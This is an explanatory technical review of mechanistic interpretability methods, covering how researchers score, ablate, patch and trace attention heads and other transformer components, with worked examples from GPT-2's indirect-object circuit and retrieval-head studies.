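# Methods for assigning functions to the components of language models

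## What it means to say that a component has a function

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it does this, so its parts come without labels describing what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts do, and they often make claims about single parts, such as that one attention head retrieves a passage from a long document or that another suppresses a name.

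A component is any part of the model whose output a researcher can isolate, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron or a direction in the space of the model's internal vectors. Its function is what it contributes to a stated behaviour on a stated set of inputs. The same head can contribute to several behaviours and do different things on different text, so a claim about its function is hard to test if it leaves out the behaviour or the inputs.

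### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Much of the vocabulary for analyzing their components comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, 50,000 or more. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector: hundreds of numbers long in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), and both add their output to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its value after layer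 $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's heads and MLP block. Each $\text{Attn}_k$ is itself a sum, with one term per head. This is why it makes sense to talk about components at all: what a head wrote at a given position is a separate term, and a researcher can read it off, delete it or exchange it for another. The residual stream does no processing of its own. A later component can use an earlier one's output only by reading it from the stream, and whatever a component has written stays there unless another one cancels it.

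Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At position $i$ a head computes a query from the vector there, and compares it with a key computed from the vector at each position $j$ up to $i$. The comparison yields attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one over $j$. The head then writes a weighted mixture of what it read:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

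The head's four weight matrices affect its output only through two products. Elhage and colleagues call $W_Q^\top W_K$ the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads, and $W_O W_V$ the OV circuit, which determines what it writes after reading there. A head "attends to" a token when its attention weight on that token is large.

A claim about an attention head's function has two parts, where the head attends and what it writes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A head can attend strongly to a name and still write nothing that affects the prediction. Separate circuits control the two, which can cause side effects that a short label would miss. Elhage and colleagues point out that in one-layer models without MLP blocks, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because the two circuits cannot represent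 all three words jointly.

Heads in later layers take the output of heads in earlier layers as input. This output can enter a later head's queries or keys, which changes the positions it attends to, or its values, which changes the information it passes on from those positions. An MLP block instead acts on each position separately, with the same weights at every position. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and the entries of its output are the neurons.

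The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into a raw score (logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Layer normalisation rescales the vector before it enters a component. Researchers usually treat the scale as fixed for a given input, so accounts that add up components' contributions are slightly approximate.

Researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is linear in the final vector, so a component with output $o$ makes a direct contribution of $o \cdot (W_U[\text{right}] - W_U[\text{wrong}])$, up to the final rescaling. The measure misses anything that raises both logits equally, so a component that only made the model more likely to produce a name, without favouring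 either one, would score zero.

### The indirect-object task

One example recurs throughout work on component functions. Given "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Alice", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

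Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the mean logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, and much of the rest went to words other than the two names, which the logit difference does not measure.

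A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a form of activation patching and found 26 attention heads that they believe implement this procedure. Five of the roles they assigned to these heads are the most relevant here.

| Role | Position where it acts | What it attends to | What it writes |
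|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | "went" | the first "Bob" | which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token head | the second "Bob" | the first "Bob" | that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction head | the second "Bob" | "went" | the same signal, by another route |
| S-inhibition head | the final "to" | the second "Bob" | a signal that steers the name movers away from "Bob" |
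| Name-mover head | the final "to" | mostly "Alice" | the name it attends to, which raises that name's logit |

The S in "S-inhibition heads" stands for the subject of the second clause, here Bob. These heads act through the name movers' queries. Their signal carries both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues also describe negative name movers, which make the name they attend to a less likely output, and backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are missing.

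The induction heads show why a claim about a component's function must state the behaviour it applies to. As originally described, an induction head continues a repeated pattern. Given A B … A, it finds the token that followed the first A and predicts B. In the example sentence, it would predict "went" after the second "Bob". In the indirect-object circuit, the same heads instead supply a pointer to the first "Bob", and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how they do this. The name "induction head" therefore describes an attention pattern and a job the head does on other text.

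The inputs for which a function is stated matter just as much. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the right name. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day (the added sentence), and John then gives milk to someone, who should be Mary. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, this happened in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra length did not cause the errors. On the altered sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", so their label fits less well there than on the sentences for which Wang and colleagues coined it.

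Wang and colleagues assigned roles to 26 attention heads but to none of the MLP blocks. When they knocked out all MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the heads depend on at least some of those blocks.

### How researchers classify the methods

The experiments behind such labels differ widely. In *Attention heads of large language models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort these experiments by whether the researcher has to build anything besides the model under study.

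Modelling-free methods need no such construction. The researcher changes an activation inside the model, lets the rest of the computation run, and observes the output. Some of these methods modify the activation but keep part of it. For example, a researcher might take the difference between the model's internal vectors for positive and negative texts as a direction for sentiment, then add it to a head's output or subtract it. Others replace the activation entirely. Replacing it with zeros or the component's average over a dataset is called ablation, and replacing it with the component's output on a contrasting prompt is called activation patching, though Zheng and colleagues note that the literature often uses the two names interchangeably.

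Modelling-required methods construct a model, score or graph to describe the component. Some of these need training, such as a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from the model's activations) or a simplified model that a researcher studies in place of the original. Others need no training, such as a score that ranks heads by a number computed from, for instance, their attention weights, or an information-flow graph, whose weighted edges show how much each token position or component contributes to later ones. Calling a score a "model" stretches the word, but Zheng and colleagues do so because a score expresses a mathematical relation between a component's attributes and the language model's behaviour.

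Zheng and colleagues' scheme is a convenient way to organize the literature, but it separates methods that belong together. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt, reruns the model, and deletes the connection if the output distribution shifts by less than a chosen threshold. This procedure automates and repeats activation patching, but Zheng and colleagues classify it separately, among the training-free, modelling-required methods, alongside information-flow graphs.

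Learned masks fit no better. A mask has one entry per component, and training adjusts the entries so that as few components as possible preserve the behaviour. In the version that Conmy and colleagues used, each entry blends a component's normal activation with its activation on a corrupted prompt. The method trains something, and it intervenes on the model at every step of the training. (Its name, Subnetwork Probing, does not help, since Conmy and colleagues removed the probe.)

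Zheng and colleagues also describe probing in an unusual way, as using a classifier to sort attention heads into functional classes. In the classic probing studies that Barez and colleagues review, researchers tested whether they could recover a property of the text, such as syntactic category or sentence length, from the activations.

When judging a claim about a component's function, whether the researcher changed the computation matters more than whether they built a model. Researchers can find correlations by observing a run, but they have to intervene to learn what would have happened if the computation had been different.

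### A ladder of claims

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks the possible claims about a component from weakest to strongest. Huang states the ranking in one line. Applied to a supposed name-mover head, it is roughly as follows.

1. Correlation: something measurable about the head goes along with the behaviour. Across 500 samples, for example, Wang and colleagues found that the more the name movers attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of its logit (correlation above 0.81).
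2. Decodability: a classifier can recover a relevant property, such as which name is the repeated one, from the head's output. The information is there. Whether any later component uses it remains open.
3. Intervention effect: changing the head's output changes the model's answers. Huang asks for an effect that shows up on fresh data and exceeds that of matched controls, meaning random sets of heads of the same size, also drawn from the same layers where possible, that get the same treatment.
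4. Specific causal contribution: the effect belongs to this behaviour, and is more than general damage that would spoil any task.
5. Mechanistic role: an account of what the head computes, covering what it reads, what it writes and how later components use the result.

Huang rates the evidence from an ablation experiment on GPT-2 small as showing an intervention effect but nothing stronger, because the effect was not reliably specific to the task.

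The ladder ranks claims by strength, but a component can meet the standard for a higher rung without meeting the standard for a lower one. For example, if a head writes nearly the same vector whatever the text, no classifier could decode anything about the text from it. Yet later components may have come to depend on that constant, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Setting the head to zero would then change the output, which would count as an intervention effect.

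### Necessity and sufficiency

"The head matters for the task" can mean that the task fails without it, or that the task succeeds with it alone. Barez and colleagues define a measure for each. Let $M$ be the average performance on the behaviour and $S$ a set of components:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact model})}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{everything outside } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact model})}$$

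The two can come apart completely, as a model with just two relevant components, A and B, shows:

- If the answer is right whenever A *or* B works, then A has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1.
- If the answer is right only when A *and* B both work, then A has necessity 1 and sufficiency 0.

In the "or" case, a researcher who removes A sees no change and may wrongly conclude that A does nothing. Another who removes everything except A sees the behaviour survive and may wrongly conclude that A is the only component responsible for it. Wang and colleagues use a case of this kind, two identical circuits running in parallel, to argue that sufficiency alone cannot show a circuit to be complete. When they ablated all heads outside their own 26-head circuit, the logit difference fell by about 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, a sufficiency of 87%.

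The choice of $M$ needs some care. If $M$ is accuracy on a choice between two names, a model that guesses still scores 50%, so a component whose removal destroys the behaviour entirely gets a necessity of only about 0.5. Logit difference works better because it is zero when the model gives both names equal logits, although a component that pushes against the right answer gets a negative necessity.

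Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both measures with the values for random component sets of the same size. They add a measure of specificity, which is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of controls, because almost any component looks specific if the controls are tasks it could hardly affect.

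### How far each method reaches

The strongest claim a method can support on its own about the original model depends on whether the method changes the run and whether it trains anything.

| Method | Changes the model's run? | Trains anything? | Strongest claim on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-free score | no | no | correlation |
| Information-flow graph | no | no | correlation |
| Probe | no | yes | decodability |
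| Simplified model | no, only the substitute's | yes | none; it supplies a hypothesis |
| Ablation | yes | no | intervention effect |
| Activation patching, including ACDC | yes | no | intervention effect |
| Learned mask | yes | yes | intervention effect |
| Adding or subtracting a direction | yes | no | intervention effect |

A researcher may be able to fully establish an attention head's mechanistic role in a simplified model, because there is little enough to examine. Assigning the same role to the corresponding head in the original model is an extrapolation until someone tests that head.

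The interventions that share an entry also differ in what they test. Ablation removes everything a component contributes that varies with the input, and sometimes more. Patching between two prompts that differ only in a name tests only the information that distinguishes them, so a positive result is more informative about what the component carries. Any of the interventions can establish specific causal contribution if the researcher repeats it on control behaviours and finds little change.

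An ablation result does not establish a component's mechanistic role on its own. Huang lists activation patching, directional interventions and analysis of how the effect depends on the input as the kind of evidence still needed. By this standard, the name-mover label in the indirect-object circuit is better supported than the duplicate-token label. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues examined where the heads attend, what their OV circuits write and how changing their output affects the logits. For the duplicate-token heads, they had attention patterns and patching results, but for lack of time they did not check whether the QK circuit detects matching tokens or whether the OV circuit copies positions.

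## Scoring components without training anything

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 candidates for any role, and testing them one at a time by intervention takes at least one extra run per head and prompt. Researchers therefore tend to begin with a training-free score, which uses only quantities that an ordinary run produces, so a single run is enough to score and rank every head. This ranking is on the lowest rung of Huang's ladder, and its usefulness depends on how closely the score matches the role the researcher has in mind.

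### The induction score

Researchers look for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, on random tokens that appear twice in the same order, since neither grammar nor stored facts can help a model predict the second copy. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens followed by the same 1,000 again. If one copy has length $N$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, the induction score of a head is

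$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m=1}^{N-1} A_{N+m,\;m+1}$$

Position $N+m$ in the second copy holds the same token as position $m$ in the first, so position $m+1$ holds the token that followed it the first time. In A B C D E A B C D E, the second B is at position 7, and the score counts the head's attention from there to position 3, which holds C. A head that always put all its attention on position $m+1$ would score 1.

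The offset of one position matters because attention from a token to its own earlier copy is the pattern of a different component, the duplicate-token head in the indirect-object circuit. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) computes a separate score for that pattern alongside the induction score. Published descriptions of the induction score sometimes disagree on the offset. The methods text of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), for example, gives the target as the token that preceded the earlier occurrence. A short sequence like the one above is a good way to check a score before reusing it.

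The same paper defines an induction head by both its attention and its output. Its QK circuit must find the right position, and its OV circuit must copy, meaning that it raises the logit of the token the head attends to. The induction score measures only the attention. Wang and colleagues checked both in GPT-2 small and found that heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores and among the 20 whose output pointed most strongly towards the correct next token. Most of the name movers and backup name movers also wrote in that direction on random tokens, so a ranking by output alone would have mixed them in with the induction heads.

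A score also has to be compared with chance. In a context of four tokens, a head that attends at random puts about a quarter of its attention on any one of them. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulates random attention and finds that a weight has to reach 0.72 to be above chance at the 1% level when the context is 4 tokens long, 0.35 at 8 tokens and 0.16 at 16. With two copies of 1,000 tokens, uniform attention would give a score below 0.001. A score of 0.2 is therefore consistent with chance in the 4-token context but far above what uniform attention would give in the longest one.

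### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that let a model find a fact in a long document. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the researcher inserts a short sentence (the needle) into a long unrelated text and asks a question that the needle answers. As the model generates its answer, a head earns credit for a token under two conditions:

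- The token belongs to the needle.
- The position to which the head gives its largest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

If $g_h$ is the set of tokens for which head $h$ earns credit and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Because only the largest attention weight counts, a head with 0.45 of its attention on the right token and 0.46 on the first token of the text gets no credit. This can easily happen, since many heads put their attention on the first token when they have nothing to retrieve.

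Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 insertion depths. They checked by hand that the model could not answer from stored knowledge. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. A head can average 0.3 by copying three tenths of every needle or by copying whole needles in three tests out of ten, so Wu and colleagues also counted how often a head copied at least one token. In a long-context version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 12 heads did so in every test.

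Other attention-based scores vary the same few ingredients. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, wrote them in one general form, with three choices:

- the tokens from which attention is measured, either those of the prompt or those of the answer
- the summary of attention to the evidence, either a yes-or-no test of the largest weight or a sum of weights
- the way of pooling samples, either by averaging or by counting how often a head is selected

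Park and colleagues worked with models that take images and text and locate an object from a description. Starting from one version of the score, they changed one ingredient at a time, masked the 20 top-ranked heads, and measured the loss of accuracy in four models. Changing the summary or the pooling made little difference. Masking heads chosen by their attention from the answer tokens reduced accuracy far more than masking heads chosen by their attention from the prompt tokens. Park and colleagues note that earlier work on text retrieval, using a method called QRHead, had found prompt tokens more effective, so the best choice seems to depend on the task.

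### The negative attention score

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, studied why models answer "No" too readily when a prompt tells them to answer Yes or No. They suspected heads that attend to the word "No" in the instruction whatever the question is. For a prompt of length $L_x$ whose instruction ends at position $L_I$, the negative attention score of a head is

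$$\text{NAS} = \sum_{i=L_I}^{L_x}\left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right)\cdot\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

The first factor is large when the head puts much of its attention on the two answer words, whichever one gets more. The second is positive when "No" gets more attention than "Yes". If a head, from one position, puts 0.1 of its attention on "Yes" and 0.3 on "No", the first factor is 0.4, the second is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and the product is about 0.44. Swapping the two weights gives −0.44, equal weights give 0, and weights of 0.01 and 0.03 give about 0.04. If the head has the original weights of 0.1 and 0.3 at each of 50 positions, the products add up to a score of about 22 for the prompt.

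Zheng and colleagues restate the formula with a sum over every position. The original sum starts after the instruction because tokens cannot attend to words that come later, so including earlier positions would make the logarithm undefined.

The formula adds up scores across positions instead of averaging them, so longer questions give larger scores. This does not affect how heads rank on the same prompts, but it makes totals from different datasets hard to compare. The logarithm also has no upper limit. A head with attention of 0.3 on "No" and 0.001 on "Yes" scores 1.72 at one position, almost four times as much as the head in the example, although both attend equally to "No".

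Yu and colleagues summed the negative attention score over all heads and compared the total with the model's confidence in "No" on 1,500 questions from three datasets. The correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.63 across four models. The 100 highest-scoring heads overlapped by 74% to 80% across common-sense, mathematical and logical questions. They also fine-tuned the query and key weights of high-scoring heads on questions whose answer was "Yes". On rephrased arithmetic problems, the share of true statements that Llama 3 8B accepted rose from 34% to 84%, but its accuracy rose only from 53.7% to 54.5%, so the training made it readier to say "Yes" without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning randomly chosen heads worked less well, which supports the ranking. But some variants of the training improved performance while raising the negative attention score,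 so the score and the bias don't always change together.

### What attention leaves out

All these scores measure where a head reads, which its QK circuit determines, but not what it writes. An attention score would rank negative name movers together with name movers, although the two have opposite effects on the name they attend to. Similarly, a head with a high negative attention score could attend to "No" while making the model less likely to output it.

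As a partial remedy, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescales the results to sum to one. This reduces the weight on positions from which the head reads almost nothing. The rescaled weights still don't indicate the direction in which the head writes.

Direct logit attribution measures the direction. It takes the output $o_h$ of a head at the position where the model predicts the answer, and projects it onto the row $u_y$ of the unembedding matrix that belongs to the answer $y$:

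$$\text{DLA}_h(y) = u_y \cdot o_h$$

Subtracting the same quantity for a wrong answer gives the head's direct contribution to the logit difference, as defined earlier.

Direct logit attribution doesn't measure how a head affects the answer by changing what later components do. S-inhibition heads work this way, by changing the name movers' queries, so the method can rank them low even when the behaviour depends heavily on them. It can also rank a head too high if a later component cancels what the head wrote. Both errors are more likely for heads in early layers, which have more components after them.

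Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tried to improve on the plain projection by multiplying it by the head's share in the residual stream. They tested the score on a small classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text that tries to hijack a language model. When they chose heads on correctly detected attacks, ablating the top six lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.912 to 0.898. That is a drop of 0.014, compared with 0.009 for the plain projection. When they chose heads on harmless prompts, the drop was 0.009, compared with 0.015 for the plain projection. The comparison includes no random heads, so drops this small do not show that either ranking beats chance. Bouger and colleagues suspect redundancy in the network, and they name the projection from middle layers as the main weakness of their method.

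### Logit-Contribution Scoring

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) introduces LOCOS, a score for retrieval heads based on direct logit attribution. LOCOS is meant to find heads that do non-literal retrieval, where the model has to work out the answer from the meaning of a passage. The paper uses the NoLiMa benchmark, which hides a fact in a long text and asks a question that the model cannot answer by matching words. In one example, a head has to read from "Eiffel Tower" for the model to answer "Yuki", the name of a character. The head attends to a different token from the one the model produces, so the earlier retrieval score gives it no credit. The top head's retrieval score fell from 0.97 on literal needles to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

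LOCOS has three steps. The first computes how much a head adds to the logit of the correct token $y_t$ by reading from each position $j$ at generation step $t$:

$$\phi_{t,j} = A_{tj}\; u_{y_t}^\top W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Gema and colleagues give an example of two heads that both read from "Eiffel Tower". Head A has an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is orthogonal to the direction for "Yuki", so its contribution is close to zero. Head B has a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3 logits. LOCOS therefore selects head B, whereas scoring by attention would select head A.

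The second step compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of $n$ tokens among $N_t$ available positions,

$$\Phi_t^{+} = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}, \qquad \Phi_t^{-} = \frac{n}{N_t - n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

and the quantity of interest is $\Phi_t^{+} - \Phi_t^{-}$. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from everywhere, perhaps because the token is common, gets a difference of zero. In a worked example with made-up but typical numbers, a 12-token needle sits in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 logits and the other 2,988 positions contribute 58.3. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the latter becomes 0.23, so the difference is about 4.5. Although this head counts as a strong retrieval head, over 90% of its push towards "Yuki" comes from outside the needle. The score compares contributions per token, and a high value does not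 mean that the needle supplies most of what the head writes.

The third step averages the difference over every point at which the model produces a correct answer token, using only trials in which the model answered well enough. Scores can be negative.

### Testing LOCOS by ablation

Gema and colleagues scored the heads of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested the rankings on 800 separate NoLiMa trials. They disabled the top-ranked heads with a form of mean ablation that fixed each head's query at its average, so that its attention no longer depended on the question. They graded the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads ablated were as follows.

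| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention only, needle against rest | 0.148 |
| Retrieval score on literal needles | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

With random heads, the value stayed between 0.358 and 0.402 at every number of heads tried. LOCOS also brought the value close to zero in four of the other five models, and to 0.077 in the fifth, Qwen3-32B.

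The third row is a control that keeps the score's comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but replaces $\phi$ with the attention weight. On Qwen3-8B, it retains about half of LOCOS's advantage over the retrieval score without using any information about what the heads write. The OV circuit mattered more in Qwen3-32B, where the attention-only ranking left 0.346, and hardly at all in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only ranking did better than LOCOS. Ablating 20 heads left 0.118 with attention alone and 0.369 with LOCOS.

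The direct projection may have caused the reversal. To test this, Gema and colleagues replaced it with a tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that partly corrects for what later layers do. This closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but made the choice of the first few heads worse. The Gemma result remains unexplained. They conclude that including the OV circuit makes a ranking more dependable across models, but not always stronger.

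LOCOS selects heads that write towards the answer, so removing them must lower the answer's logit, whether or not they retrieve anything. The ablation test could therefore be circular. To address this objection, Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads at the bottom of the ranking. They interpret these heads' strongly negative scores as large contributions to the answer from outside the needle. Ablating these heads did no more damage than ablating random heads.

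This only partly answers the objection. A head that reads the needle and pushes against the answer also gets a negative score, and removing it should not hurt performance. In addition, the ablation changes where a head attends but leaves its OV circuit intact, so a head that gathers its contribution from all over the text may still contribute much of what it did before.

When Gema and colleagues ablated the top LOCOS heads, factual recall and simple arithmetic stayed near their normal levels, so the damage was not general. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, ablating 50 of these heads cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.55 to 0.08. For the Gemma and OLMo models, ablating heads chosen by the older retrieval score lowered MuSiQue accuracy more than ablating LOCOS heads did. Ablating LOCOS heads also impaired literal retrieval in five of the six models,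 so the heads are not specific to non-literal retrieval.

The ranking is much weaker evidence about single heads. Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time, moving each head's activation from a run with the needle into a run without it. This took roughly a hundred times as much computation as LOCOS. Only 2 of the top 10 heads by patching were also in the LOCOS top 10 for Qwen3-8B, and 3 for Gemma-3-12B. Some heads may rank high in LOCOS because of the direct projection, particularly several in the first layer of the Gemma model. Others may matter only jointly, because parallel heads make up for the loss of any one. Gema and colleagues accordingly present their top heads as important collectively, and a high rank does not show that a particular head is indispensable.

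### Attention scores on literal retrieval

Attention-based scores work well for literal copying, and Gema and colleagues show why. The retrieval score and LOCOS rank heads alike when each head writes the token it attends to and concentrates its attention on one position, and the unembedding vectors of different tokens are nearly orthogonal. The rankings agree because knowing where a head reads is then enough to know what it writes.

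Wu and colleagues masked the top retrieval heads and tested the models on needles they had not used for scoring. With 50 of these heads masked, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect. Models first lost parts of the needle and then began to invent answers, still in fluent English. Masking also impaired step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to refer back to the question, but made little difference when the model answered directly from stored knowledge.

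Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found a sharper contrast between removing retrieval heads and removing random ones. The models had to repeat a random five-character passphrase hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of text, and always succeeded when unmodified. In OLMo-2 7B, zeroing the output of 87 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while zeroing 87 other heads chosen at random did not change it. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy to 0.58, and zeroing 58 random heads had no effect. The list of retrieval heads for Qwen may be incomplete, or other heads may be able to take over their function.

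Two details limit what these results support. In this experiment, Bayram matched the random sets in number but not by layer. Also, a model scores zero on an exact-match test whether it can no longer retrieve or no longer writes sensible text, so a second task is needed to show that the OLMo result is specific to retrieval.

Which heads are retrieval heads is also less certain than the effect of removing them. Bayram used a simplified score that measures how often a head's largest attention weight at the answer position falls anywhere on the needle. A stricter score is based on attention from each token of the correct answer back to the needle. The lists from the two scores shared only 22% of their combined heads in Qwen2.5 and 47% in OLMo-2. Two papers that describe "retrieval heads" in the same model may therefore be describing largely different heads if they use different scoring rules.

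### From a score to a claim

Researchers have to define a component's role before they score it, and precisely enough to determine the formula. "This head retrieves" could mean that it attends to the relevant passage, that it copies a token from there, or that it writes an answer inferred from it. A sum of attention weights measures the first, the retrieval score measures the second, and something like LOCOS measures the third. A researcher who computes several scores and then names the role after whichever gives the clearest ranking has not tested a hypothesis about what the components do.

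The test should use different prompts from the scoring, because a ranking always fits the prompts that produced it to some extent. Scoring can work with few prompts, which leaves more for the test. Park and colleagues recovered nearly the same top heads from 5 to 10 examples as from 200. New prompts of the same format only show whether the result depends on the particular prompts used for scoring. Supporting a claim about retrieval in general also requires a different task, as in the MuSiQue test of LOCOS.

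To test whether a model's answer depends on a component, you have to change something inside the model. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026), a method for tracing answers to their sources in documents with text and images, can look like such a test, but it changes only the input. It runs the model once on the original document and once with the evidence replaced by material from another document, then scores each head by how much its attention to that place drops. This is better than a single run because it filters out heads that attend to the place whatever it contains. But the score only shows that a head responds to the evidence, not whether the answer depends on that head.

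The choice of controls can also make a ranking look better than it is. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* draws its random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score. This keeps weak induction heads out of the control group, but the controls may then come mostly from different layers than the top-ranked heads, so a difference in damage could reflect the heads' layer rather than their role. Drawing as many low-scoring heads from each layer as the ranking selected there would rule out that explanation.

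## Drawing information-flow graphs from a single run

Scores measure each component separately, but many components, such as the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit, affect the answer mainly through what they pass to later components. Researchers draw information-flow graphs to show these connections. Some obtain the edge weights by patching (ACDC) or from gradients (EAP-IG), and others draw the graph using a trained replacement model. The methods below calculate every edge weight from the activations stored during one ordinary run.

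### Information Flow Routes

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) use the vectors in the residual stream as nodes. Each token position has two nodes per layer, one after the attention heads add their output and one after the MLP block does. Each edge is one of the vectors summed to produce a node, which may be the previous vector in the stream, the MLP block's output, or what one head carries from one position. To separate a head's output by position, they treat its attention weights as constants, which makes the output a sum of terms $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, one for each position $j$ the head reads from.

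Every node is therefore a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, and an edge gets more weight the closer its vector lies to that sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\right), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The rule comes from ALTI, a method for measuring how attention mixes information between tokens. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced ALTI in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*.

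As an example, take three contributions that add up to $y = (4, 2)$, so that $\lVert y\rVert_1 = 6$.

| Contribution | Distance to $y$ | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = (3, 1)$ | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| $z_2 = (2, 0)$ | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| $z_3 = (-1, 1)$ | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The third vector supplies half of the second entry of $y$ but subtracts the same amount from the first, and its importance is zero. A vector pointing in the opposite direction to the sum would also get zero, because the rule doesn't assign negative weights. A component that cancels part of other components' output can therefore look the same as one that does nothing.

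The algorithm starts from the final vector at the last position. It keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, moves to the nodes at the other end of those edges, and repeats until it reaches the embeddings. In the example, $\tau = 0.4$ would keep only $z_1$, and $\tau = 0.3$ would keep $z_1$ and $z_2$. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04. The algorithm applies the threshold at each node separately, so with $\tau = 0.04$ it keeps a chain of three edges with an importance of 0.05 each, even though the product of the three is 0.000125.

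Edge weights also depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. An MLP block enters the sum as one vector, while the attention output enters as many small ones, so MLP blocks tend to get larger weights for this reason alone.

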